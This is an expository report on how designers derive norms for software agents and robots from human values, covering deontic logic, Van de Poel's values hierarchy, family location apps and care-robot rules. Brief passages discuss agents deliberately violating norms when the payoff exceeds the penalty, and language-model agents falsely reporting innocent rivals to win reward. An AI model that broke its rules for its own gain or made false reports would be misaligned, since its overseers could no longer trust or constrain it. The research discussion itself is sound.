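# Deriving Norms for Software Agents from Human Values

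## Values, norms and design requirements

In research on software agents, a norm is a rule about what a program must, may or must not do in a given situation. Computer scientists and philosophers of design have developed ways to derive such rules from human values, such as safety or privacy. They aim for rules definite enough for a program to follow. Much of the vocabulary comes from deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies duty and permission, and from work on systems in which many programs interact.

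Phone apps that let parents and children share their location illustrate the difference between values, norms and design requirements. According to Kayal's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Normative Social Applications*, which covers families with children of elementary school age, parents use these apps mainly for safety, but the constant monitoring takes away some of the children's privacy and some of their chances to take responsibility for themselves. Safety and privacy are values. "Share your location when you are at the park" is a norm. "Send the phone's position to the parent's phone within 30 seconds" is a design requirement. An engineer can test the requirement, but the norm and the values are the reason for the test.

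Two families can share the value that Kayal labels family security and still need the app to behave differently. One lets its child wander around the neighbourhood alone, and its app need only notify the parents when the child leaves familiar streets. The other lives in an unsafe area and wants a warning as soon as the distance between parent and child passes a limit.

### What the terms mean

A value is something that a person or group holds to be important in general. This definition describes people's attitudes, and Van de Poel (2024), in the handbook chapter *Design for values*, points out that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, which does not make discrimination valuable. He thinks designers should aim for what people have reason to value, and examine what users tell them with that in mind. This matters for deriving norms because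 a norm that faithfully serves a bad value is bad, however carefully it was derived.

A design requirement is a specific, testable property that a system must have. A norm is less specific and concerns conduct in a situation. The park norm could hold between a parent and a child without an app, if the child rang home from a phone box.

A software agent is a program, sometimes one that controls a robot, that chooses its own actions to serve a goal or a user. The survey *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, by Santos, Zahn and colleagues, uses a broader textbook definition, under which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Almost any phone app is an agent by that definition, but the interesting cases are apps that make decisions, such as whether to message the parents when a child takes a detour.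 A system in which several agents interact under explicit norms that they can in principle violate is usually called a normative multi-agent system.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Norms come in three kinds. An obligation concerns what the agent must do, a permission what it may do, and a prohibition what it must not do. Logicians can make do with one of these and define the other two from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional scheme, which starts from obligation. Write O(p) for an obligation that p be the case. Then:

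- a prohibition on p is an obligation that p not be the case: F(p) = O(not p);
- a permission for p is the absence of any such obligation: P(p) = not O(not p).

"The app must not show the child's position to strangers" and "the app must keep the child's position from strangers" express the same norm. Under the scheme's definition of permission, a child who must share a location also may share it, because the child has no obligation not to share it. A parent who tells a child "you may switch sharing off at Grandma's" usually means something stronger, that both switching it off and leaving it on are fine. The scheme calls this "optional".

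Obligation behaves much like necessity in logic. The important difference is that an obligation can hold even when the agent fails to meet it, whereas anything necessarily true is also true.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) tests for norm violations against a knowledge base, the store of facts available to the system. An agent violates an obligation to do p when the obligation's condition holds and p does not follow from the knowledge base. It violates a prohibition on p when p does follow from the knowledge base. If the knowledge base contains every relevant fact, these tests fit the definition of a prohibition as an obligation not to act. But a phone's knowledge base is incomplete. Suppose the rule is that a child must not leave the neighbourhood, and the phone's battery dies. Under the test for prohibitions there is no violation, because nothing shows that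 the child left. If the rule is instead worded as an obligation to stay in the neighbourhood, the other test reports a violation, because nothing shows that the child stayed. The designer's choice of wording therefore determines whether missing information counts as a violation.

Three kinds of norm may also be too coarse. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a psychological analysis of human norms written for people who build robots, notes that English expresses degrees of strength, from "it is suggested" to "it is required" and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". It proposes replacing the three labels with a number between 0 and 1, where 0 is a prohibition, 0.5 a permission and 1 a full prescription. An agent that cannot meet all its norms could then break the weakest. Most formal work keeps the three labels and represents a norm's strength separately, often as the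 size of a penalty.

### The parts of a formal norm

Researchers do not agree on what a formal norm must contain, but Santos and colleagues compared the norm languages of 33 papers and found a common core: a kind (obligation, permission or prohibition), a behaviour, and the party the norm binds. That party can be a single agent, a role or an organisation, and the behaviour can be an action or a state of affairs that the agent has to bring about. Many languages add a condition that brings the norm into force, a condition that ends it, and a sanction or reward. In a stock exchange example from the survey, the intermediary in a share sale must agree to the terms of the contract upon signature, and the norm applies in the United States from noon until just before midnight on one day in 2005.

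Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, write a norm as a kind, condition, action, deadline and penalty, in that order. Their example agent plans the response to an earthquake, and one of its norms is ⟨f, detectShock, buildShelter, 3, 5⟩. The "f" marks a prohibition. Once the agent has detected a shock, it must not start building a shelter for 3 units of time, and a violation reduces its utility by 5 units. The notation doesn't specify whom a norm binds, because the model has only one agent.

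The table sets those two norms beside the park norm, with an invented time limit for the park.

| Part | Park norm | Shelter norm (Shams and colleagues) | Water norm (Shams and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | obligation | prohibition | obligation |
| Whom it binds | the app on the child's phone | the planning agent | the planning agent |
| Condition | the child arrives at the park | the agent detects a shock | the agent detects poison in the water |
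| Content | share the location with a parent | build a shelter | stop distributing water |
| Time | 5 minutes | 3 time units | 2 time units |
| Sanction | none | a cost of 5 | a cost of 10 |

An obligation's deadline is the time by which the agent has to act. Without one, the agent could put the action off forever and never violate the obligation. A prohibition's deadline is the time after which the agent is free to do the prohibited action again.

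The table's second row turns "Share your location", which sounds like a rule for the child, into a rule for the app. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, treat an agent as the representative of a person, its principal, and hold that the person bears the consequences, much as a business owner answers for a government filing that an accountant prepared. With a seven-year-old's phone, it is less obvious whether the principal is the child who carries it or the parent who pays for it. Kayal deals with part of this by using social commitments, norms that record an agreement between two parties. The debtor owes the action, and the creditor has a claim to it. Either the parent or the child can be the debtor.

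The condition also needs a definition. A phone's location is a set of coordinates, so someone must specify the boundary within which a position counts as being at the park. Deontic logicians call this kind of rule a constitutive norm, as distinct from regulative norms, which are obligations, permissions and prohibitions. If the boundary is wrong, the app can comply fully with the regulative norm and still give the parent no useful information.

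### Making an action impossible and forbidding it

Apple's FindMyFriends lets a user ask to be notified whenever another user reaches a certain place. Kayal observes that such rules always execute and that the app cannot set them aside in exceptional circumstances. It would report a child's arrival at the bakery, for example, even if the child were there to plan a surprise party.

Regimentation means building a rule in so that nobody can break it. Regulation, also called enforcement, leaves the agent able to break the rule but gives it reasons not to. Noriega and colleagues credit the distinction, in this setting, to Jones and Sergot, and give the example of a bank whose software can keep an account from going below zero but cannot stop the customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Software can block only what happens inside it, so the location app can refuse a stranger's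 request for the child's position but can do nothing about a child who leaves the phone under a friend's pillow. Noriega and colleagues add that a rule an agent cannot violate begins to look less like a norm and more like a law of physics.

Blocking norm violations guarantees compliance. Shams and colleagues accept this but object that an agent may be better off breaking a norm when keeping it would mean giving up an important goal. In their earthquake scenario, a camp for survivors is worth 18 units and needs a shelter, and the penalty for building the shelter too soon is 5. If the agent could get the camp only by breaking the norm, the violation would leave it 13 units ahead. This result depends on the numbers chosen, and an agent whose penalty is set too low will break norms it should have kept.

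Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that designers can write constraints that cover every situation exactly only for small, controlled environments. Elsewhere, some situations will not fit the constraints, as when a driverless taxi breaks the speed limit because its passenger has a medical emergency. An agent's reasons for disobeying can also reveal a fault in the norm. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to make violations impossible in digital settings, where blocking people is much easier than on a street. Doing so can infringe people's basic rights and make society less safe.

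That warning seems right in general, but it does not apply to every rule. It would be hard to name an exception that justifies showing a child's location to a stranger, so a designer may as well block it.

A norm that agents can violate needs somebody to notice violations and respond to them. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes language-model agents that receive their norms in plain language, as part of their prompts, and can report one another. In the simplest version, the system removes every reported agent, which then earns nothing more. Since the agents compete for a limited reward, each has a motive to report an innocent rival. On the timing of checks, *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) contrasts building designs, which are checked automatically once before construction, with agents, which make decisions every day and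 so need continuous checks.

### Norms, common practice and preferences

Social scientists often use "norm" for what people in a group commonly do and expect of each other. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* counts an instruction to act or not act in some context as a norm only if enough people in the community follow it and also demand that others follow it. The second condition separates norms from preferences. Many people put milk in their coffee, but this is a preference because nobody demands it of others, whereas standing in line for the coffee is a norm. Values such as fairness or dignity are broader than both and bear on many kinds of action in many settings, while norms are local. When researchers asked people what one should do in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people gave were specific to the scene.

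In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) distinguishes a single agent's norms from its preferences. Norms determine which actions are permitted, required or prohibited, while a "value system" ranks outcomes by cost, benefit and risk. The agent would use the ranking to choose between train and plane. Norms and rankings can conflict, because running a red light is prohibited but may rank well if the time saved outweighs the risk of a fine.

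The location app shows why "norm" should not mean common practice here. A rule that a mother and her son agreed on this morning binds the app, even though it is not common practice anywhere. Kayal therefore sets customary rules aside and uses "norm" only for obligations and prohibitions that regulate conduct. This report uses the word in the same sense but includes permissions, so a norm is a rule that somebody has laid down, whether or not anyone yet follows it.

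Current work on language models still uses the other sense. In *NormGym* (2026), an agent joins a simulated community that follows one of the benchmark's fifty norms without stating it. The agent has to infer the norm from how the others behave and what draws a public sanction. *Reading the Room* (2026) studies a similar skill and leaves the norm unstated because stating it would reduce the task to following instructions. It also notes that group enforcement can sustain almost any arbitrary rule, such as a dress code, even if the rule has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. A norm of that kind may have no value behind it. Research of this sort infers rules from behaviour, whereas deriving norms from values starts with a reason for the rule.

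### Why put anything between values and requirements

People want norms between values and requirements because values are vague, while requirements are precise but don't show their purpose. Values are fairly stable, and a family will still care about safety and privacy after changing phones and apps. But they can be interpreted in different ways, as Van de Poel shows by applying three readings of privacy to the design of a health app. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as it can and delete it after a while. If privacy is control, the app needs an interface where users decide who sees what, and a database to record their choices. If privacy means that information goes only where it is appropriate, such as to the doctor but not the employer, the designers have to establish norms about sharing before they build anything. A tester can quickly check the requirement that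 a child's location arrives within 30 seconds, but the requirement doesn't show why the location is shared, so it can't help anyone decide whether the rule should still apply after the child turns twelve. The norm "Share your location when you are at the park" is concrete enough to argue about and still plainly concerns safety. Van de Poel concedes that the stability of values has limits. Google Glass, the camera-equipped spectacles, bothered people even when it was not recording, and designers who had thought of privacy as a matter of data had to consider physical space too. His three-layer hierarchy of values, norms and requirements is a design method. An agent designed with it need not contain any norms itself, and whether agents should reason with norms at all is a separate dispute.

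## The three-layer hierarchy from values to requirements

Van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy in 2013 as a contribution to value sensitive design, an approach to technology that Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1980s. People in that field agreed that designers should build moral values into products, but few had studied how to turn a value like privacy into a property that an engineer can build. In Van de Poel's hierarchy, designers translate a value into general norms, and then translate each norm into specific requirements. In practice they may go straight from value to requirement, but he thinks it still helps to analyse this as two steps.

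He calls this translation specification, and separates it from conceptualisation. Conceptualising a value means clarifying what it means in general, which takes little knowledge of any particular product. The three readings of privacy (secrecy, control and appropriate flow) are conceptualisations. Specifying a value means working out what it requires in one context, which takes a lot of knowledge about that context. Specification also adds content, because a requirement about databases, for example, goes beyond the general meaning of "privacy".

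### Hens in cages

Van de Poel's main example is the design of battery cages for hens in industrial egg production. Designers at first cared mostly about economic efficiency, and they worked to requirements such as eggs per hen and feed conversion (the amount of feed needed to produce the eggs). Animal welfare later became a concern too, but designers couldn't design a cage for it until someone had worked out what it involves.

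According to ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural environments, a hen fares well if it can meet the needs it has in natural circumstances. This account led to four norms. Hens should have enough living space, nests to lay in, freedom to scratch and bathe in dust, and perches to rest on.

Governments then turned the norms into requirements. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), which reports on a lecture by Van de Poel, gives the minimum living space as 450 square centimetres of floor per hen (less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper), with a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area. European rules also required nests and perches in "enriched" cages.

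### When a translation is adequate

The step from value to norm is the stranger of the two because it goes from saying that something is good to saying what somebody should do. Van de Poel connects values to norms through reasons. In slides put online by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, he ties values to reasons for responding positively to a thing, which other considerations may outweigh. A car's safety gives people such a reason, while its being red probably does not. A norm then tells people which response to make.

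This gives him two criteria for the first step. Each norm must be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together must be a sufficient one. Living space alone would not be sufficient, since a hen in a large bare cage still has no nest. Appropriateness is harder to judge. A norm requiring farmers to breed hens that don't mind crowding might reduce the birds' distress, but it is doubtful that this is a fitting way to care about their welfare.

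The fitting response also varies from value to value. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, distinguish values that a design should promote from values that it should respect. Designers usually turn a value to be promoted into a criterion to meet as far as possible, and a value to be respected into a limit that no acceptable design may cross. A family's location app could promote safety as far as possible and treat the child's privacy as a limit, or it could promote privacy and treat safety as the limit. The two apps would behave quite differently even though both designers took both values seriously.

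Van de Poel describes three ways to turn a norm into a more specific requirement. Designers can narrow its scope, so that a rule about hens becomes a rule about hens in cages. They can make its goal more precise, so that "enough" space becomes 450 square centimetres. They can also specify the means, such as a perch to meet a hen's need for rest. The same methods apply to the norm "Share your location when you are at the park". The scope becomes one park and children under twelve, the goal becomes a position accurate to 20 metres within 30 seconds, and the means becomes the phone's satellite receiver.

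Sharpening the goal seems the riskiest of these. Once a number replaces "enough", an inspector can check the cage with a tape measure and never look at whether the hen can turn round comfortably.

Both criteria also assume that the product should exist. Someone at the lecture asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed that what to design matters morally, but said that his approach does not cover it. This is a serious gap, because a set of norms can look sufficient for a cage when the value was a reason to get rid of the cage.

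### Asking what a requirement is for

Designers can also read the hierarchy from the bottom, by asking what a requirement is for. With the old cage requirements, for example, asking why anyone cares about feed conversion leads to economic efficiency, a value that may never appear in a list of technical targets. A team can use this method to recover the values behind an existing design, even if its makers never wrote them down, and then argue about whether those values were the right ones. Van de Poel expects people to go up and down the hierarchy several times, revising values and requirements as they go.

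The relation "for the sake of" runs only one way, so if a perch is there for the sake of rest, rest is not there for the sake of the perch. Going up the hierarchy, one eventually reaches something that people want for its own sake. Justification, however, can run both ways. Van de Poel notes that it makes sense to say that hens should have space because their welfare matters, and also that welfare is a value partly because hens should have space. When someone at a lecture asked him how one can argue that privacy matters, he answered that one has to appeal to other values, for example by saying that moral autonomy depends on privacy. Such arguments either end in a value that needs no further support or form a network in which values support each other. If they form a network, the top of a hierarchy is only the point where the designers stopped asking for further reasons.

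A good value at the top of the hierarchy does not by itself justify the norms and requirements below it. Animal welfare justifies the 450-square-centimetre requirement only if each translation from value to norm to requirement was adequate.

A design can also meet its requirements while the value still suffers. Efficient light bulbs are the standard example. Each bulb used less energy, but people put up more lamps in more places, and the expected gain in sustainability did not occur. The hierarchy breaks a value down into properties of components, but one can only tell whether the value has been served by looking at the whole system of products and people. Van de Poel accepted that designers often have to look beyond the product.

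### From cages to agents

"Hens should have enough living space" states an end for designers to achieve without specifying who has to do what. Van de Poel calls such norms end-norms. With a software agent, it also matters whether a norm could bind the agent itself, as some norms in the literature on the hierarchy can. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution*, guidance from a European project on digital farming, derives a prohibition on manipulating or steering users' decisions from the value of autonomy. The requirements under this prohibition are to reveal the available options, give information about them, and show their pros and cons. An advice program could meet all three requirements and still steer a farmer by listing its favourite option first and describing it more warmly. A program that also had the prohibition could check such behaviour against it.

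Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Autonomy*, applied the hierarchy to the design of AI systems that make morally significant decisions. The layers are the same, with requirements or goals at the bottom. Dignum also formalizes the upward links between layers using the philosopher John Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C". In a given context, achieving a certain goal counts as complying with a norm, and complying with the norm counts as serving a value. The same kind of rule makes a set of coordinates count as "the park".

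Computer scientists already had a use for such rules in agent institutions, which are rule-governed settings where programs deal with each other. Aldewereld and colleagues published work in 2010 on making these institutions' abstract norms concrete, and Dignum cites it as one method for linking values to formal system requirements. A monitoring program detects only particular events, but given suitable counts-as rules, it can work out from them which requirements hold, and then infer which norms the agents have kept and which values they have served. A person still has to write each rule, and a rule such as "450 square centimetres counts as enough space in a cage" is as open to dispute in formal notation as it is in a regulation.

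The requirements at the bottom of the hierarchy depend on who makes the decisions. Dignum describes several arrangements. In regimentation (which Dignum calls regulation), people can do the moral reasoning beforehand, as on a smart highway where the road infrastructure controls the cars. An artificial moral agent weighs the moral consequences of its decisions as it makes them, and has to explain them in moral terms. According to Dignum, both arrangements need a formal link from values to norms to behaviour. If a person stays in control, Dignum asks instead for software that keeps the user aware of the situation and can explain itself.

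A care robot shows why an agent might need more than the bottom layer. Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, in *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* (2018), want engineers to make values operational so that each rule can still be traced back to the value it came from. Their robot looks after an elderly person who would like a pizza. It should let the person decide whether to order one, but not how much to pay, because the price tag and the norm of paying the listed price settle that. Respect for the user's autonomy therefore leads to different norms at two stages of the same purchase. A robot with only the resulting rules could not work out what to do at a stage its designers hadn't thought of.

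### Accountability for an armed drone

In *How do we ensure we remain control our autonomous weapons*, Verdiesen, a major in the Dutch army, applies the hierarchy to a much harder case. A convoy is taking food to a refugee camp in Turkey, near the Syrian border, with an armed autonomous drone overhead. The drone detects a vehicle approaching at speed, carrying four people who seem to have large weapons. It identifies the driver as a known insurgent, attacks, and kills all four.

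Verdiesen expects people to see different values in this. Soldiers in the convoy would think of their security, and local residents who may be related to the dead would think of accountability and human life. Aid workers would care about security and the food deliveries, and would also want an account of the attack, especially if residents said the car was just driving by. Verdiesen is guessing here and says valid results would need an empirical study.

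The essay then picks accountability, partly because it appears most often in research on such weapons, and derives two norms from it: transparency of decision-making and insight into the algorithm. Transparency leads to requirements that the weapon display its decision tree, the variables it weighed (such as the expected collateral damage of alternative attacks) and the sensor images it used to tell fighters from civilians. Insight leads to requirements for a screen that shows the algorithm in readable form and a way to download any changes the algorithm has made to itself through learning, so that an outside body such as a war tribunal can study them.

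All of these requirements are about making information available. None requires a commander to explain the attack or anyone else to listen. The two norms may be a sufficient response to the value if accountability only means that one can find out why the weapon fired, but not if it means that somebody has to justify a decision to people who can pass judgement on it. The two norms are hardly norms at all by the definition in the previous section, since "transparency of decision-making" names neither an action nor anyone who has to perform it.

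### Two teams, one value

Van de Poel acknowledges that the steps are not deductive. One can agree that animal welfare matters and deny, without contradicting oneself, that a hen needs 450 square centimetres. Two competent teams can therefore start from the same value and end up with different norms. In an example from the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum, repeated by the Delft Design for Values Institute, a hospital asks designers to protect privacy in its patient records. The designers might let authorised staff see only particular fields of each record. A critic who takes privacy to mean control over information about oneself might want a system that gives only the patient access by default. Both systems protect privacy, but they would work very differently in an emergency.

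A hierarchy may make a debatable choice seem as well justified as the value at the top. The hospital can say that it "designed for privacy" and point to a neat diagram as evidence.

Van de Poel replies that the method is meant to show people what they disagree about, not to pick a winner. In the lecture he conceded that different stakeholders can come up with very different hierarchies, and suggested using them to map opinions. Two people may disagree about whether a value is relevant, how much it matters compared with others, how to understand it, or what it requires in this design. Different disputes need different methods. Measuring hens may help settle how much room a hen needs to turn round, but it won't settle what welfare is. Van de Poel also argues that designers in a democratic society owe it to the people their choices affect to be open about those choices, even though openness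 doesn't necessarily make the choices better.

Norms do not follow from values by logic, and this looseness can even be useful. Because a value allows several adequate specifications, designers who run into a conflict can try another one, which Van de Poel calls respecification. Suppose a family has specified safety as "the parents always know where the child is", which clashes with the child's privacy. The family could instead specify safety as "the child can always reach a parent", which is arguably also adequate and clashes far less with privacy.

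The reply works for disagreements that show up in the diagram, and some don't. The Delft institute's write-up argues that the usual three layers should be four, with conceptualisation between values and norms. It asks whether a different understanding of animal welfare would have led to different norms for hens. Van de Poel had raised this himself in a note in 2013, suggesting that one could define welfare by how animals feel, which researchers might measure through stress. He added that appeals to what is natural are shaky, since nobody would count killing as part of human welfare because people felt a need for it in natural circumstances. Someone comparing two three-layer diagrams would see "animal welfare" at the top of both and different norms below, with no explanation of why the norms differ. Van de Poel lets designers divide each layer into sublayers, so they can easily add the missing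 step, but they have to remember to do it. The drone example has the same problem, because whether Verdiesen's two norms suffice depends on what accountability means, and the diagram has no place for that.

Still, the drone hierarchy supports part of the claim. The essay lays out its norms and requirements one under the other, so a reader can see within a minute that none of them specifies who is accountable for the attack. Someone who had only the software would take much longer to notice. A diagram doesn't show the alternatives its makers rejected or their reasons, so a team that wants a real debate has to record those separately.

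The same norm can also be placed under different values. For a German app that collected health data during the Covid-19 pandemic, Umbrello and van de Poel place a norm about privacy and consent under the value of avoiding harm. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, which applies the same set of norms to a care robot for elderly people, places the same norm under respect for human autonomy. Both placements are sensible, and Umbrello and van de Poel say that no route from values to requirements is exclusive or exhaustive. They drew up their hierarchy for the app only after its release, so it shows that the method can describe a design but does not show whether the method can improve one.

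Machine learning makes the link between layers even weaker. Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to pick out suspicious tax returns and wants it to be free from bias. The designers forbid the use of ethnicity as an input, and later postcodes too, because they can stand in for ethnicity. The network may still learn a pattern that amounts to a biased rule, which nobody wrote and nobody can find by inspecting the network. The system would then meet every requirement but violate the norm. Umbrello and van de Poel propose monitoring the system after release and redesigning it when necessary. They also suggest training the network for fairness as well as for catching fraud.

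More recent work tries to make the lower layers precise enough for a computer to check. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) represents values as normative goals next to a system's ordinary goals, and turns them into structured rules that software can check for conflicts before anyone builds the system. Its example is a network of medical sensors worn on the body. The check would catch two rules that contradict each other, but not a rule that misrepresents the value it came from.

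There is little evidence of how well frameworks for bringing values into design work in practice. Winkler (2023), in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, counted more than 18 of them and found that nobody had developed the same software in parallel under different frameworks to compare the results. Researchers mostly present case studies, which can't show what the team would have built otherwise. Winkler's workaround was to assess the ethical and innovative potential of the requirements people write, without waiting for finished software.

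In Winkler's experiment, starting from the concept of value in IEEE Standard 7000, an engineering standard for handling ethical concerns, led to fewer functional requirements (those that specify what a system does) than asking for goals (p = 0.005) or for user requirements (p = 0.008). This suggests that the wording people start from affects what they derive, as one would expect if the steps are not deductive. The experiment does not test the three layers themselves. Such a test would give several teams the same value and the same product, have only some of them draw a hierarchy, and see whether those teams build something better or at least find out sooner what they disagree about. Verdiesen's own later research on autonomous weapons used the hierarchy for orientation and inspiration rather than applying it strictly, because Van de Poel and Peter Kroes had argued in 2015 that any attempt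 to measure how well a design serves a value rests on further value judgements and so cannot be objective.

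## Eliciting norms from the people affected

Verdiesen had to guess what soldiers, residents and aid workers would care about after a drone attack. Designers can also ask such people, and several research groups have developed procedures for turning the answers into norms. The procedures differ mainly in whom the researchers consult and how much they decide beforehand.

### What parents and children said

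In 2014 Kayal and colleagues published a study of what matters to families when children start going out alone. They planned to build an "ePartner", a program on the child's phone that would act as a teammate and adapt to the rules of each family or school. They thought a language for such rules should fit the lives of the people using it, so they talked to families before designing one.

They recruited six parents and six of their children, aged six to eight, in a town of about 30,000 people in the south-west of the Netherlands. They found the participants through a single contact, who was involved in the school board and a youth centre and suggested other people.

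The participants met in three focus groups. At the first, the parents heard how a family might use an ePartner and rated their agreement with claims about its good and bad effects. Each parent then took home a cultural probe, a kit containing a map, an instant camera, postcards, sticky notes, pens and glue. People use these kits to record whatever they like about their lives, with almost no instructions, and the results give designers ideas. Three weeks later the parents explained what they and their children had collected. While drawing on the map, one parent had realised that the researchers now knew the child's route to the football field. Finally, an experienced primary school teacher asked the children what technology they used, what they were allowed to do and how they got in touch with each other.

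Kayal and colleagues analysed the transcripts using grounded theory, in which researchers build a theory from the data instead of testing an existing one. They labelled passages, grouped similar labels into themes, refined the groups over several rounds, and looked for links between the themes. The three themes in their model were activities (such as playing with friends), concerns (such as contact with strangers), and limitations (such as distance).

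The researchers turned to values when they noticed how often people called something good or bad. One parent had asked for a child-friendly internet that was "safe and enclosed". The researchers restated this as the claim that it is good to protect children from the unsafe side of the internet. They then matched the claim to "family security", one of 36 values on a list that the social psychologist Milton Rokeach published in 1973. Seven values came up more than once: family security, freedom, independence, friendship, social recognition, inner harmony and responsibility.

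In the resulting model, families' values drive their activities, concerns threaten those values, and limitations get in the way of them. Norms for the ePartner support the values by promoting activities, easing concerns and overcoming limitations. For family security, the researchers suggested requiring the ePartner either to block unsafe websites or to tell the parent when the child opens one. Either norm would ease the parent's concern, but a child would probably find being reported much worse than being blocked. The model provides no basis for choosing between them, so a designer would have to consider the child's freedom, which these families also cared about.

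The interviews also led to norms about location sharing. For example, some parents did not want their child to receive location messages from outside the family during dinner or homework. This preference became a time-limited prohibition meant to support responsibility and inner harmony. The language Kayal had developed could express nearly all of the rules that four other parents and four children later made up.

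A second researcher, who had not seen the data before, checked passages containing about a fifth of the labels. This researcher accepted roughly 60% of these labels, questioned 20% and rejected 20%, and the original team agreed with about half of the rejections. Another team might therefore have produced a somewhat different set of themes. The check covered only the labels, and the researchers acknowledge that the step from a parent's remark to a value on Rokeach's list rests on their own judgement.

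Rokeach's list of values affected the result. It has no entry for privacy, and the researchers had classed privacy as a limitation, something that can obstruct what families want to do. Privacy is therefore not among the seven values, although parents talked about who might see their children's routes. Kayal's thesis relies on earlier literature when it treats privacy as a value that location apps put at risk. The seven values still cover part of what privacy protects. The thesis places the children's wish for less monitoring under freedom, and a norm against sharing a child's location with strangers under family security. Because that norm is then about keeping the child safe, it gives little reason to withhold the location from a company that only wants to sell things.

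### From a robot's capabilities to its rules

The families discussed an app that did not exist yet. Another procedure, SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural), starts from a list of what the agent can do. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the original method. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) makes it part of a longer process that runs from planning an agent to verifying it.

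Their example is a mobile robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It helps the person cook a simple pasta dish and calls emergency support if it detects a fall or a fire. The project team chose these two jobs with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

**Listing capabilities.** The developers list what the robot can perceive and do. Some entries are events, which happen at an instant and have names beginning with a capital letter, such as MealTime or CallEmergencySupport. Others are measures, which the robot reads when it needs them, such as userOccupied. The list affects which norms matter, because a camera raises privacy questions that an infrared motion sensor mostly avoids. Norms can also add to the list. To call for help after a fall, the robot only needs to detect the fall and make the call. But existing ethical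 frameworks suggested that it should also check whether the person wants help, so Calinescu and colleagues added a measure called humanAssents.

The stakeholders then choose the general principles that apply. They can draw on laws, professional codes, UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, religious doctrines, customs and public opinion. Townsend and colleagues start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of seven: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), benevolence, self-improvement and justice. They add others, such as autonomy, and leave the list unranked because they think a principle's importance depends on the context. The principles for the care robot are beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy.

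**Finding proxies.** A robot has no sensor for autonomy, so the stakeholders look for a stand-in for the principle that the robot can act on, which Calinescu and colleagues call a proxy. For autonomy they use assent, meaning the person agrees to what the robot proposes.

**Mapping proxies to capabilities.** Townsend and colleagues mapped six proxies for three principles to the capabilities of a robot that helps people dress. Assent, for example, maps to humanAssents, which relies on voice recognition. To guide discussion, they ask stakeholders what a principle is meant to protect in the case at hand and how a robot with these capabilities could put it into practice.

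A rule has the form "when this event happens, then give this response", with an optional condition and time limit. One or more "unless" clauses, called defeaters, can follow. If a defeater's condition holds, its response replaces the original one, and if the defeater has no response, the rule does not apply. If the conditions of several defeaters hold at once, the outermost defeater takes precedence.

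Calinescu and colleagues give three sample rules for the care robot. The table sets each "unless" clause on its own line.

| Rule | Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | `when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes` | At mealtimes, the robot tells the user within 10 minutes. |
| R1, exception | `unless userOccupied then RemindLater` | If the user is busy, the robot reminds them later instead. |
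| R2 | `when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes` | If the smoke alarm goes off, the robot calls emergency support within 2 minutes. |
| R3 | `when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes` | If someone is on the floor, the robot calls emergency support within 4 minutes. |
| R3, exception | `unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes` | If the person does not assent, the robot must not call for 4 minutes. |

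R3 expresses autonomy as an exception for assent. The robot detects assent by voice recognition, so whether it calls for help depends on the voice recognition result. R3 forbids the call for only four minutes and after that neither forbids nor requires it, so it leaves open what the robot should do if a person who refused help is still lying there.

Stakeholders rarely get a rule right the first time. Townsend and colleagues start with a rule that the dressing robot must open the curtains whenever the user asks, which respects the user's autonomy. But the user may be undressed, so they add an exception that has the robot keep the curtains closed in that case and explain why. This protects privacy but limits autonomy somewhat. Refusing may also upset the user, which would be a harm, so they add another exception that has the robot open the curtains anyway if the user is highly distressed.

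The final rule can therefore expose an undressed person to the street at a moment of great distress. Townsend and colleagues regard this as a trade-off for the stakeholders to negotiate, but others might think that distress is a reason to protect someone's privacy more carefully. Townsend and colleagues also mention that the robot could open the curtains at night without violating anyone's privacy if the lights were off, which may avoid the trade-off.

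People could keep adding exceptions to the rules forever. Townsend and colleagues propose stopping when another round would add nothing relevant, and they quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), which reuses the procedure, ends it when the set of rules is stable, with every identified concern addressed and every conflict resolved. Stability in this sense shows that the people consulted have run out of objections, which depends on who they are and how long they are willing to continue.

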